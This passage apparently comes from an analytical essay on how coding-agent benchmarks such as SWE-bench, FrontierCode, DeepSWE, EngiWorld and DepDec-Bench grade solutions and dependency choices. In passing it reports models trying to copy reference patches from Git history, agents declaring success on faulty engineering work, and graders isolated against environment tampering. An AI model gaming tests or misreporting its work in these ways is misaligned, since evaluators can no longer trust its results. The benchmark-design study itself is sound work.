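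There are good reasons to expect r to differ between agents. Tests written around one patch favour an agent that has seen the patch. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added that parameter in about version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. An agent can also look up the answer. According to Shi, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the reference patch from the repository's Git history in 25% of the runs examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%, while the GPT models never did. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. An agent that does copy the reference will hardly ever be falsely rejected, so it will have an advantage over one that devises its own structure.

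A designer can look for this problem by having engineers review a random sample of each agent's failures. In the last row of the table, 21 of B's 51 points of failure come from correct solutions, compared with only 3 of A's 43. In 20 failures from each agent, reviewers would expect to find about eight valid solutions from B and one or two from A. That difference should be visible even in a sample this small, and the designer would then have reason not to trust the ranking.

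False acceptances can change rankings too. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The 19.78% is a share of accepted patches, whereas f is the share of faulty patches that the tests accept. If the stronger tests were always right, 37.8% of the leading agent's patches were faulty and the original tests accepted 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, so f was about 44% for that agent. Any valid patches that the stronger tests wrongly rejected would make this an overestimate.

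### When different behaviour is acceptable

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, which can reveal faulty patches that passed a benchmark's tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used it in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* Gorinova and colleagues, who cite the study, report that 7.8% of the patches SWE-bench counted as solved failed tests written by the projects' developers, and 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch.

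A patch that fails the developers' tests has usually broken something. SWE-bench can miss this because it runs tests only from the files that the original pull request changed. A patch that passes the developers' tests but behaves differently from the original fix may still be good. In the date bug, `isoparse` accepts "2011-11" and `fromisoformat` raises an error. Either result is fine if the issue asked only for full timestamps, but the error is wrong if the issue mentioned that users type in months. The 29.6% is therefore the share of patches that need a closer look, and for each one someone has to check whether the issue specifies what should happen on the input where the two versions differ.

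Gorinova and colleagues object to single-reference grading partly because it skips this step. A benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent solved the problem, but its tests also measure whether the agent kept the functions and signatures that one maintainer chose. In their example, an agent repairs a flaky test, one that fails intermittently, by restating the interface at a different level of abstraction. The repair is then graded on whether the reference tests still pass, even if the bug is gone. They also criticise SWE-bench for selecting tasks with a clear issue and a cleanly merged patch, which leaves out much of the work in which an agent would have to choose the design.

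For tasks that leave the agent real choices, they want tests that accept several kinds of solution. A benchmark that keeps a single reference patch should at least state which of the patch's behaviours are required and which are incidental. For the date bug, it might list reading the final Z as required and accepting "2011-11" as incidental. This is an easy and sensible improvement, but it relies on someone noticing the incidental behaviours.

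The same paper argues that benchmarks should measure the software around a model as well as the model itself. That position suits Tessl, which employs the authors and sells tools for coding agents. But the case against single references doesn't depend on Tessl's data, and OpenAI's audits support it. The paper is weaker on what to do instead. It calls for graders that specify what a system should do but not how, and describes this as the central open problem in the field.

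### Tests that leave the implementation open

The simplest remedy is to test only through a public interface, the functions, commands or web addresses that the project's users use directly. VentureBeat describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which the reference patch reorganised a private helper function. An agent wrote the same logic directly where the code needed it, and failed because the tests tried to import the helper. Tests that call only public functions don't have this problem, provided the agent can learn what those functions are from the prompt or the existing code.

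Shi's talk includes a small example, a function called `runHook` that must run any callback (a function passed to it). One test passes it an ordinary callback. Another passes it an asynchronous callback that takes ten milliseconds to finish, and checks that `runHook` waits. The agent can organise the code behind `runHook` however it likes. But a version that starts the callback and then pauses for 20 milliseconds, instead of waiting for it to finish, would also pass both tests, but fail on any callback that takes longer. Tests of the public interface miss faults like this because they check only the final result on a few inputs. A test of an internal function can reach rare cases that are hard to trigger from outside.

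Property tests try many more inputs. The designer writes a rule that every correct solution must obey, and a program generates inputs to check it. For the date bug, one rule is that two strings naming the same moment in different time zones, such as "2011-11-04T00:05:23Z" and "2011-11-04T04:05:23+04:00", must give equal times. This rule catches a parser that ignores time zones, but not one that drops the seconds or returns the same date for every string.

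Another rule catches both of those. It requires that a random time written out with Python's `isoformat` parse back to the same time. On Python 3.10, though, the unrepaired code would pass this rule, because `isoformat` writes UTC as "+00:00" and so never produces the final Z that caused the bug. Each rule misses some faults, so the designer needs several. The generator also has to produce only the kinds of input the prompt specifies. If it produces week-numbered dates that nobody asked for, the tests will again reject correct solutions.

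Differential testing can work as a grader too, if the designer compares the agent's solution with several valid implementations. On a full timestamp ending in Z, `isoparse`, the iso8601 package and a recent `fromisoformat` all agree, so the grader can require the same answer. They disagree on "2011-11", which they either read as 1 November 2011 or reject with an error. Dropping such inputs avoids false rejections, but it lets through a parser that reads "2011-11" as a date in 2020. It is safer to keep them and accept any answer that at least one valid implementation gives. Faults that all the implementations share will still pass.

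These methods all assume that the test writer knows which functions to call, which isn't the case when the task is to design the interface. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this. FrontierCode is a benchmark that combines tests with a rubric, and it comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For some complex tasks, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the agent's names, error wording and other details. The adapted tests then run as normal. In the pylint task, such a tool could replace `get_annotation` with the name of the agent's function, so that the tests could check the diagrams.

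The model may adapt too much. If an agent's date parser returns a time that is four hours off, a model asked to make the tests fit might change the expected time as well as the function's name. Letting the model edit the application code is riskier, since it could fix the fault that the tests should catch. The model may also adapt the tests differently each time, so the same patch could pass on one day and fail on another even though the adapted tests are deterministic.

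Lu and colleagues don't give a separate error rate for adapted tests. The 81% improvement they claim over SWE-bench Pro is for FrontierCode as a whole, and they describe it in one place as a reduction in false acceptances and in another as a reduction in all wrong verdicts. A designer who adopts the method could save every edited test for inspection and let the model change names and imports but not expected values. Running the same adaptation on patches with known faults would show how often the adapted tests accept them.

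FrontierCode also grades the tests that agents write, again without prescribing their form. It runs them on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the bug. This method also accepts some worthless tests. If an agent adds a function and writes a test that imports it, the test will fail on the original code whatever it checks, because the function doesn't exist there.

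### Trying the tests on another valid solution

Whichever method the designer chooses, it is worth checking whether the tests accept a valid solution that differs from the reference. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues require each task's author to write such a solution, and if it fails, the grading is too rigid. The author also tries to pass with an incomplete or deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might. Devin helps look for these loopholes, and Cognition's researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

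For the date bug, an author whose reference fix calls `isoparse` could write an alternative that uses `fromisoformat`, put it in another file and rename the helper. If the alternative fails on import, the tests depend on a private name. If it fails on "2011-11", the author must either add that format to the prompt or remove it from the tests. A good alternative differs in everything the tests might depend on, including names, file layout, error types and the order of results. An alternative that only renames some variables will pass without showing whether the tests depend on the implementation.

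Passing this check once is still weak evidence. If the tests reject 30% of valid solutions, a randomly chosen alternative has a 70% chance of passing, and three independent ones would all pass about a third of the time. An author's own alternatives probably reveal less than random ones, because the author knows what the tests look for and tends to approach the task the same way again. Solutions by other engineers are better, and a designer who had several engineers build the full task to measure its subjectivity already has some. Failed agent patches are also easy to collect, and any that turn out to be valid show where the tests are too strict.

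Designers should also run each reference solution through its own tests, which is easy to forget. Datacurve released the DeepSWE benchmark in May 2026, and within days *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reported that four of the benchmark's 113 reference solutions failed. All 113 had failed in Kim's first run because the machine lacked software that the grader needs. After Kim fixed this, the four still failed when run alone. The whole check cost under a dollar, but Kim couldn't tell from it whether the tasks were faulty, the tests unreliable or the software environment out of date.

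### How DeepSWE grades open-ended solutions

People who know a repository well, often its maintainers, write each DeepSWE task and its hidden tests from scratch instead of taking the task from an old pull request. The 113 tasks cover 91 repositories and five programming languages. According to Shi, the average prompt has 2,158 characters, about half as many as in SWE-bench Pro, while the average reference solution has 668 lines.

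The tests in *DeepSWE* check the behaviour described in the prompt. According to Datacurve's documentation, they accept any solution whose observable behaviour is correct, whatever its internal names or structure. The grader never uses the reference patch, which is there so that reviewers can check the task. In version 1.1, the grader extracts the agent's commits as a patch, applies them in a clean copy of the environment and runs the tests there, so the agent can't pass by tampering with the machine it worked on. Datacurve also removed the later Git history that an agent might copy a solution from. Each run gets a pass or a fail, along with the fraction of tests passed.

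Behavioural tests can distinguish real omissions from differences of style. Shi's team found that Claude models dropped part of a multi-part request in roughly two-thirds of the runs it examined. For example, a model asked to support both ordinary and asynchronous hooks might build only the ordinary kind. A behavioural test would fail that solution because the asynchronous hooks are missing, regardless of how the agent organised the code for the ordinary ones.

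VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's audit found close to zero false rejections and false acceptances in DeepSWE. However, Datacurve was auditing its own product, and the figures again measure disagreement with a judge. Part of the improvement may also come from the prompts. Shi admits that some of them still hint at a method so that agents can make progress, and false rejections are easier to avoid when the prompt leaves agents fewer choices. Datacurve may add a language model as a judge, which would let it remove these hints and accept a wider range of solutions.

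Scores on DeepSWE also vary widely between models. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. This spread makes the benchmark more useful for comparing models, but it isn't evidence that the tests are fair. Harder tasks, or tests that reject one model's valid work more often than another's, could produce the same spread.

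### Measuring the finished design in EngiWorld

Other branches of engineering have long specified what a part must do and left the designer to work out how. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents with 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs. The tasks include mechanical parts, circuit boards, physical simulations, building models, machining and 3D scenes. Experts build a reference solution for each task to show that the task is solvable and to calibrate the grader, but any submission that meets the engineering requirements passes.

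The grader reopens the agent's submitted files and measures them. For a mechanical part, it may check the overall dimensions, the volume, and whether a hole goes all the way through. Numbers must fall within a tolerance, for instance 0.005 to 0.08 mm on the outline of a cross-section. Circuit connections must match exactly, and simulation results must be close enough to the expected values. A task counts as solved only if the submission passes every check. Two parts built by different sequences of operations both succeed if their measurements are right.

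Some tasks ask for a better design instead of merely a valid one. The grader first rejects any design that breaks an engineering constraint. For designs that improve on a starting point, the rest of the calculation is:

quality = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result), limited to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a bracket weighs 10 kg at the start and 8 kg in the reference design. An agent that gets it down to 9 kg scores (9 − 10) ÷ (8 − 10) = 0.5. One that reaches 7 kg scores 1, the same as the reference, because there is no extra credit for beating it. The reference sets the scoring scale, but the agent's bracket can have a different shape. Of 231 runs on tasks of this type, 169 scored zero, mostly because the design broke a constraint, and only 9 earned full marks.

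Gao and colleagues also checked the graders against alternative solutions. Task authors labelled each alternative as valid or defective, and a second person reviewed the labels without seeing the grader's verdicts. The graders accepted all 85 valid alternatives, of which 80 solved a simulation task with a different program and five were different lightweight designs. The graders also rejected all 42 defective submissions, but these were easy to reject because they were either empty or reported measurements without a design. The result therefore provides very little evidence about false acceptances. A much harder test would be a bracket that passes every measurement but would crack at an unchecked corner.

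Seven models attempted 306 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. Every model scored zero on 129 tasks. Agents often announced success without noticing their errors. In one run, the agent cut a fluid channel from the wrong face of a part. In another, the agent gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the circuit board. It then reported that the work met every requirement, and a grader that relied on that report would have accepted the design.

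Four engineering problems in the benchmark come in two forms. One form prescribes which programs to use, in what order, and which files to pass between them, and the grader checks those files as well as the final design. All 28 runs of this form failed. The other form leaves the method to the agent and checks only the final design, and 13 of 28 runs succeeded. Gao and colleagues conclude that the agents could reach the engineering goal and that passing work between programs was the main obstacle.

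That is plausible, since only 6 of the 168 runs with prescribed programs succeeded, and files did get lost or garbled between programs. In one run, a drawing lost its scale when the next program imported it. But the open form also removes some checks, and in the prescribed form a missing intermediate file fails every later check that depends on it. Some of the 28 failed runs may have ended with a usable design. Grading only their final files would show how many did, and so how much of the difference comes from the agents rather than the stricter grading.

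## Scoring dependency choices

All four repairs of the date bug can pass tests that check only behaviour, so a benchmark of dependency choices needs other measures. Singla and colleagues propose five for DepDec-Bench. They describe the harness, the program that would run and grade each attempt, but report no scores for any model. The scores below for the date bug therefore come from applying their written definitions, not from a run.

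### What the harness does with a patch

Each task comes with a fixed snapshot of the repository, its tests, a reference date and a definition of which packages count as already available. A package might count because its code is in the repository or because it appears in the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project installs. The harness applies the agent's patch, installs the packages under controlled conditions and runs the tests. If the harness starts from a clean environment, the tests will also fail on import when an agent has installed the iso8601 package on its own machine but not added it to the manifest.

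The harness then computes the reuse score, which gives credit for using a suitable package that the project already has. It gives this credit only if it detects the package loading during a specified test run, for example in a log of imports. This is better than searching the patch for the package's name, but a package can load without the new code using it. If another file in the project imports dateutil, the log will list dateutil even when the patch contains a hand-written parser. An unused import in the new code would have the same effect. Recording which functions the new code calls would solve both problems, provided the tests reach that code.

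A penalty also applies when an agent adds a package although an existing dependency or the standard library would do. Lockfiles make this penalty harder to apply because they also list indirect dependencies, which are packages that other packages need. For example, a project that uses pandas, a data-analysis library, also gets dateutil because pandas requires it. An agent could use dateutil without adding it to the manifest, but the code would break if pandas stopped requiring it. Adding dateutil to the manifest is safer, but an automatic check could mistake it for a new dependency. The task's author should decide beforehand how to score a patch that does this.

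The third measure checks added and updated packages against an allowlist and a denylist. The prompt supplies these lists in the policy-specified track, while the benchmark applies its own, without showing them to the agent, in the policy-unspecified track. In one example from the latter, the agent must fix the signature check on a webhook, an automatic message from one web service to another. A patch passes if it calls an approved library such as Python's `cryptography`, and fails if it uses an unapproved package or implements the cryptography itself, which the benchmark always treats as unsafe. The ban on custom code is easier to defend here than for dates, since a small mistake could let an attacker forge messages and ordinary tests would probably miss it. Withholding the allowlist is harder to justify, because an engineer could pick a reputable library that isn't on it.

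The fourth measure compares the chosen versions with security advisories, the public notices of known flaws, as they stood on the reference date. If researchers announced a flaw in release 1.4.2 of a package on 10 March, an agent that picks that release passes if the task is dated 1 March and fails if it is dated 20 March. This avoids unfairly penalizing agents for flaws that nobody had yet reported. The harness must also hide releases that came out after the reference date. Otherwise, an agent that asks for the newest release will get one that the saved advisories don't cover. The harness should also check the version that the package manager installs because, as Sharma and colleagues note, a manifest may allow a range of versions, and the package manager can install an older one from that range.

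If the chosen version is vulnerable or breaks the rules, the harness looks for the smallest version change that leads to an acceptable release, and the last measure records the size of that change. Many packages number their releases in three parts. Moving from 1.4.2 to 1.4.5 is a patch-level change, to 1.5.0 a minor one, and to 2.0.0 a major one, which warns users that existing code may stop working. In the master's thesis *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems*, the paper's lead author, Singla (2026), calls the size of the change a useful but incomplete proxy for the engineering effort. For instance, a major upgrade is painless if it removes only functions that the project never called.

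### How the four date repairs would score

The prompt in the paper's date-parsing example bans new dependencies. A solution that calls dateutil's `isoparse` passes, while one that adds a package or uses a hand-written parser fails. The table is based on four assumptions: dateutil is in the manifest, the project runs only on Python 3.12, the tests use full timestamps ending in Z, and the reuse score counts only packages the new code calls.

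| Repair | Tests | Reuse score | Unnecessary addition | Stated policy | Known-vulnerable version | Verdict in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `isoparse` from dateutil | Pass | Credit | No | Follows it | None added | Pass |
| `fromisoformat` from the standard library | Pass | No credit | No | Follows it | None added | Not mentioned |
| The iso8601 package | Pass | No credit | Yes | Breaks it | Depends on the version | Fail |
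| A hand-written parser | Pass, if correct | No credit | No | Follows it | None added | Fail |

The table omits the size of the repair because it doesn't apply to any of the rows. Three of the patches add no dependency version that could be repaired, and every release of iso8601 would violate a ban on new packages.

The second and fourth rows differ only in the last column. None of the five measures distinguishes a one-line call to Python's own parser from a hundred-line hand-written parser. In the example, the hand-written parser fails because of a separate condition against reimplementing the logic.

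### How a rule can bring back a single right answer

Read literally, the example passes only a patch that calls `isoparse`. A patch that calls `fromisoformat` fails, even though it follows the only rule in the prompt. The Python documentation lists a full timestamp ending in Z among the inputs `fromisoformat` accepts. The formats it doesn't accept include dates without a day, dates written as a year and a day number, and fractional hours and minutes, but this task needs none of these.

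Singla and colleagues accept the standard library elsewhere. They recommend it in their family of tasks about avoiding unnecessary additions, and in their penalty they treat it as an alternative to a new package. The same patch could therefore pass or fail depending on which family the task belongs to. The example is only a few words long, and Singla and colleagues may well intend to accept both functions, but a grader built from those words would reject a good solution.

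A preference for `isoparse` used to be easier to justify, because Python's documentation warned that `fromisoformat` couldn't parse arbitrary ISO 8601 strings and pointed readers to `isoparse` instead. Python's developers removed the warning in May 2022, when they extended the function (*gh-80010*, Python-checkins mailing list). In *Parse "Z" timezone suffix in datetime*, a discussion on Python's forum, one participant described dateutil, the package that provides `isoparse`, as a 1.3 MB dependency and observed that it doesn't cover the whole standard either.

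The task's author could write the rule without naming a function, so that it accepts any patch that adds no package and leaves the parsing to maintained code, whether in dateutil or in Python itself. The harness could then run the tests on the oldest version of Python that the project supports. If that is 3.10, `fromisoformat` will fail on the final Z, which the agent could have foreseen by reading the project's settings. If the project supports only 3.12, both repairs will pass.

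The condition against reimplementation is also open to dispute, partly because of Singla's own later work. For the thesis, an agent wrote local code to replace the parts of nine JavaScript and TypeScript packages that particular repositories used. Across 180 pairings of a repository and a package, the replacements preserved 99.8% of the checks, and 166 preserved all of them. The checks were the repositories' own tests and builds, so they could have missed faults in rarely used cases, and somebody has to maintain the new code. But the result makes it hard to treat every local replacement as a failure. Unless the project's rules require reuse, it seems better to measure and report how much existing code a patch duplicates.

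*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures duplication this way, but for functions inside a repository rather than packages. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 tasks, each a chain of about five requests that build on one another. The reference solution reuses some of the repository's functions, and the reuse rate is the share of these that the agent's code also calls. This measure has the same weakness as the date example, because an agent that calls a different but equally suitable function gets no credit.

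A separate measure detects duplicated logic. It counts an existing function as reimplemented if the new code doesn't call that function but calls at least 80% of the functions it calls, excluding Python's built-in ones. It applies only to functions that make at least three calls to functions that aren't built in, so it would miss a date parser made entirely of basic string operations. The share of chains containing a reimplemented function rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates hardly changed.

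The share of chains containing a duplicate cannot fall, because a chain stays in the count once it has one. If every request carried the same 13.8% chance of introducing a duplicate, about 52% of chains would have one after five requests (1 − 0.862⁵ ≈ 0.52). The rise shows that duplicates accumulate, but not that the agents produced them at a faster rate as the work went on.

Rules about versions can also be too narrow. Sharma and colleagues, for example, require the latest release. In one of their tasks, a Kotlin project has to work with version 7 of the Java Development Kit, which dates from 2011. Both agents chose an old Kotlin release in most runs to stay compatible, and the measure counted those choices as stale. There is a security argument for the strict rule, as Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues,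 but some projects may have both problems because they are neglected. DepDec-Bench's measure accepts any compliant release without a known vulnerability on the reference date. This suits a benchmark of choices better because several versions can pass.

### What agents and humans chose in real pull requests

Singla and colleagues studied 117,062 dependency changes in public pull requests to show that dependency choices have consequences. The data came from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests by coding agents, with a smaller set by humans for comparison. They used regular expressions to find each package that a pull request added, removed or updated in a manifest. They looked up the newly chosen versions in an advisory database, counting only flaws that were already public when the author opened the pull request.

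| Result | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Versions selected, in additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Selections with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a safer version was available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of these, the repair needs a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus vulnerabilities introduced | 826 − 924 = −98 | 1,975 − 659 = +1,316 |

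Agents and humans could both have avoided most of their vulnerable selections, since a safer version already existed. They differed more in the repairs required, as 340 of the agents' selections would need a major upgrade compared with 85 of the humans', although the two groups selected similar numbers of versions. One likely reason is that agents recall old version numbers from training data, and the fix may be several major releases later. Sharma and colleagues saw newer agents type outdated versions from memory, but neither study tests this explanation for the 340 cases.

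The main limit of the comparison is that agents and humans weren't doing the same tasks. Singla's thesis describes the human pull requests as a contextual baseline, not matched controls. If maintainers kept security updates for themselves and gave agents new features to write, humans would fix more vulnerabilities even if both groups chose versions with equal care. This problem especially affects the −98 and +1,316 figures because they depend on how much repair work each group took on.

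The ranking also depends on the unit of comparison. Human pull requests in this dataset contained 9.6 dependency changes on average and agent pull requests contained 1.6. Humans therefore introduced about ten vulnerable selections per 100 pull requests and agents fewer than three, which reverses the order in the table. The rate per selection better shows how well each group chooses versions, but the rate per pull request may be more useful to a maintainer who wants to know the risk in the next one. Neither rate accounts for the difference in tasks.

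According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the AIDev dataset uses bot accounts, labels and commit metadata to identify agents' work. This adds some uncertainty, because work that someone produced privately with an agent and submitted under their own name could be classed as human.

The two groups may also come from different kinds of project. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones, all from repositories with at least 500 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. The edition described in *AIDev* (2026) lowers the threshold to 100 stars and has 33,596 agent pull requests, but the human set is about the same size as before. Many of the agents' pull requests therefore probably come from smaller projects than the humans' do.

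The agents are also old by now. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates their pull requests to between December 2024 and July 2025 and attributes 21,799 of them, or 65%, to OpenAI Codex, so the percentages mostly describe Codex in its early months.

A fairer comparison is possible with the same data. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) notes that AIDev records the task type of human pull requests but not their commits or reviews, and uses GitHub to fill in the missing details. Other researchers could do the same and compare agents' bug fixes with human ones in the same repository. They would still struggle to tell whether a new package was necessary, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. Their study therefore supports the measures of vulnerable versions and repairs, but offers no evidence about how often agents ignore a package they could have reused.

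### Separate measures or one total

Singla and colleagues list the five measures separately and give no weights for combining them. A combined score would be easier to put on a leaderboard, but the choice of weights can decide which agent ranks first. In the made-up example below, agent A is better at reusing packages and agent B is better at avoiding vulnerable versions.

| Result, out of 100 | Agent A | Agent B |
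|---|---|---|
| Reuse of existing packages | 90 | 60 |
| Avoidance of vulnerable versions | 60 | 85 |
| Total with equal weights | 75 | 72.5 |
| Total with 30% for reuse and 70% for safe versions | 69 | 77.5 |

Agent B leads when reuse counts for less than about 45% of the total. The agents' work doesn't determine the right percentage. A bank might reasonably choose B to work on its payment system, while a small team with an internal tool and little time for upkeep might choose A.

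Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the five measures overlap. An agent that adds iso8601 to the date project loses the reuse credit, incurs the penalty for an unnecessary package and breaks the stated policy. A simple sum counts that one decision three times. Picking a vulnerable version in a task that calls for a new package might count only twice, once as a vulnerability and once for the size of the repair, even if it is the more serious mistake.

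The size of the repair is especially hard to add to a total because it applies only to bad selections. An agent whose one vulnerable selection needs a major upgrade has a major-upgrade rate of 100%, while an agent with twenty vulnerable selections that need only patch-level changes has a rate of zero. Dividing by all selections, rather than only the vulnerable ones, avoids this. In the AIDev study, 0.90% of all the versions agents selected would need a major upgrade, compared with 0.21% of those humans selected.

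Separate scores for reading and reusing code can also show why an agent fails. In RepoReuse, every combination of model and agent software that Ma and colleagues tested read at least 98.9% of its own earlier functions that the reference solution reused, but called only 67% to 86% of them. A combined score would hide the fact that the agents had found the code and written something else, which a better search tool wouldn't fix.

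A total score can still be useful, because people who have to choose one agent will weigh the results somehow, and published weights are easier to criticise than private ones. A benchmark that reports a total should also report the separate results, the number of tasks behind each one, and the range of weights over which the ranking holds. If one agent does at least as well as another on every measure, no reasonable set of weights will rank it lower.

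### Simple rules as baselines

A score of 80% on dependency choices is less impressive if a rule that uses no judgement scores the same. Singla and colleagues plan to compare agents with three such rules: prefer packages that the project already has, prefer the standard library, and avoid versions with known vulnerabilities.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. In 40 of them the right choice is to reuse an installed package, in another 40 no new package is necessary, 10 require a new package and 10 require a safe version. An agent that never adds a package could choose correctly in the first 80, so a score of 78 from a more flexible agent would not show better judgement. With 25 tasks of each type, the agent that never adds a package would score about 50. Reporting results separately for each type would show when an agent scores well only because its fixed rule suits the mix of tasks.

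Since these rules can't write a patch by themselves, the easiest way to test one is probably to add it to an ordinary agent's prompt and compare the results with and without it. If "use installed packages where you can" raises the reuse score a great deal, the agent was already able to reuse packages but tended not to. The rules also provide an easy way to check the benchmark. An agent told to prefer the standard library would fix the date bug with `fromisoformat`, and if that fix received a failing mark, the designer would notice the problem with the scoring.

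Singla and colleagues also plan to vary which tools the agents can use. This would help separate poor choices from missing information, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that the difference is large for versions. Their tool, YUL, checks each declared version against the package registry, blocks the change if the version is stale, and names the release to use. With YUL installed, 39 of 42 stale runs by Claude Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release, as did 52 of 54 by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

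In npm and Python's package index, no valid run produced a stale version of the expected packages, and neither agent needed the tool. The agents mostly used commands that look up the newest release. On Maven, a package system for Java, Opus queried the registry in 24 of 30 runs and declared a stale version in 6. DeepSeek queried it in 14 and declared a stale version in 19. A benchmark that cuts off access to the registry would therefore test agents' memory for version numbers more than their judgement in choosing versions.

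An agent may not use the information it is given. In 9 of 30 runs on GitHub Actions, DeepSeek identified YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, an instruction planted by an attacker in text the agent reads. The suggested versions weren't in its training data, and in one run it rejected a real release as nonexistent. Opus did neither, but its software labelled the messages as coming from a trusted source and DeepSeek's didn't. A comparison of the two models would have to control for that difference.

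### What has appeared since the proposal

DepDec-Bench doesn't appear to be available yet. Singla's May 2026 thesis still describes building it as future work. A workshop at the International Conference on Software Engineering accepted the January 2026 paper, and the team has shared the code and data from its study of pull requests.

Other benchmarks now test parts of how agents handle dependencies. RepoReuse measures whether agents call existing functions, and Sharma and colleagues' tasks test which versions agents declare. *Update from Hell* (2026) introduces DEPBENCH, a set of 203 tasks in which an agent must repair a project that an upgrade has broken. The best of ten agent configurations, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, succeeded on 100 of them. That result supports measuring how disruptive a repair would be, as DepDec-Bench does. It doesn't show how often major upgrades break projects,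 because every DEPBENCH task starts from an upgrade that did.

None of these three benchmarks scores the choice among the four repairs of the date bug, so a designer who wants to score it will have to build the tasks. Singla and colleagues plan to build some tasks from scratch, with unambiguous dependency decisions, and to derive others from real changes to repositories. Having several engineers attempt each constructed task first would be worthwhile, since one of them would probably have tried `fromisoformat`.

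## Scoring design quality with rubrics and reviewers

Besides dependencies, maintainers reviewing a pull request care whether new code follows the project's conventions, whether the next person will understand it, and whether the agent changed files it had no reason to touch. Tests show little of this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared SWE-bench's automated grader with review by maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It found that maintainers would not merge many of the pull requests that passed the grader. METR warns that people who take benchmark scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without better prompting or human feedback.

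Graders usually score these qualities with a rubric, a list of written criteria that often carry different weights. FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, is a good example because its rubrics come from people who maintain the projects.

### From a maintainer's standards to a score

The June 2026 version of FrontierCode has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 developers to write tasks for projects they maintain, and say that each task took over 40 hours, which adds up to at least 6,000 hours.

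For every task, the maintainer writes the criteria, gives each one a weight and decides which are blockers. A blocker is a criterion that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. Many blockers concern correctness, but slow code or a patch that changes too much can also fail one. Non-blockers cover things like readability and type safety, which matter but would not necessarily prevent a merge. The score is then:

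score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, weight of the criteria it meets ÷ weight of all the criteria.

The table applies this to two patches for the date bug, using an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full timestamps parse correctly | Yes | 4 | Met | Met |
| The project's existing tests pass | Yes | 2 | Met | Not met |
| The code uses a parser that is already available | No | 2 | Not met | Met |
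| Names and layout follow the project's conventions | No | 1 | Met | Met |
| The new code is easy to read | No | 1 | Met | Met |
| Score | | 10 in total | 80% | 0% |

Both patches miss criteria worth 2 points out of 10. Patch 1 scores 80%, but patch 2 scores zero because it breaks an existing test. FrontierCode also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. Each model attempts each task five times. If the five scores were 100%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 0%, the average score would be 68% and the pass rate 80%.

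In practice, the score and the pass rate can be very close. Cognition (2026) reported on X that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full set of tasks, with a pass rate of 57.6%. Failed attempts add nothing to the score, so if both figures come from the same runs, passing attempts earned about 93% of the available weight on average (53.8 ÷ 57.6). The model would then have lost about 42 points to failed blockers and about 4 to everything else.

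The 93% average for passing patches includes the weight of all the blockers, which every passing patch earns, so it doesn't measure the share of design criteria they met. In the invented rubric, the blockers are worth 6 points out of 10, so a patch scores either 0% or at least 60%. If FrontierCode's blockers carried the same share of the weight, an average of 93% would mean that passing patches earned about 83% of the weight on the other criteria.

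The choice of blockers therefore affects scores much more than the choice of weights. If the maintainer of the date project doubled the weight on using an available parser, patch 1's score would fall from 80% to 67% (8 ÷ 12), but making that criterion a blocker would reduce the score to zero. A benchmark's author can check how much each disputed blocker affects the ranking by turning it into an ordinary criterion and recalculating the scores. If two agents swap places, their order depends on that decision, and readers should be told.

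### Criteria that need no judge

Lu and colleagues grade by running code wherever they can. They run tests to check behaviour, and shell commands to check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules. They use a language model mostly for qualities that are hard to compute, such as whether the code is idiomatic.

Two of their other checks come closer to judging design. One requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original code, but even a worthless test will fail there if it calls a function the agent added. A stronger check would put a fault into the agent's finished code and see whether the agent's tests fail. For the date bug, the harness could make the new parser ignore time zones. The function would still exist, so only a test that checks the result would fail.

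The other check limits how much of the project a patch may change. A maintainer can list the files that the agent may edit, must leave alone or must delete. The maintainer can also cap the number of changed lines or files, or the net growth of the code. A language model checks finer limits within a file, such as keeping a change inside one function.

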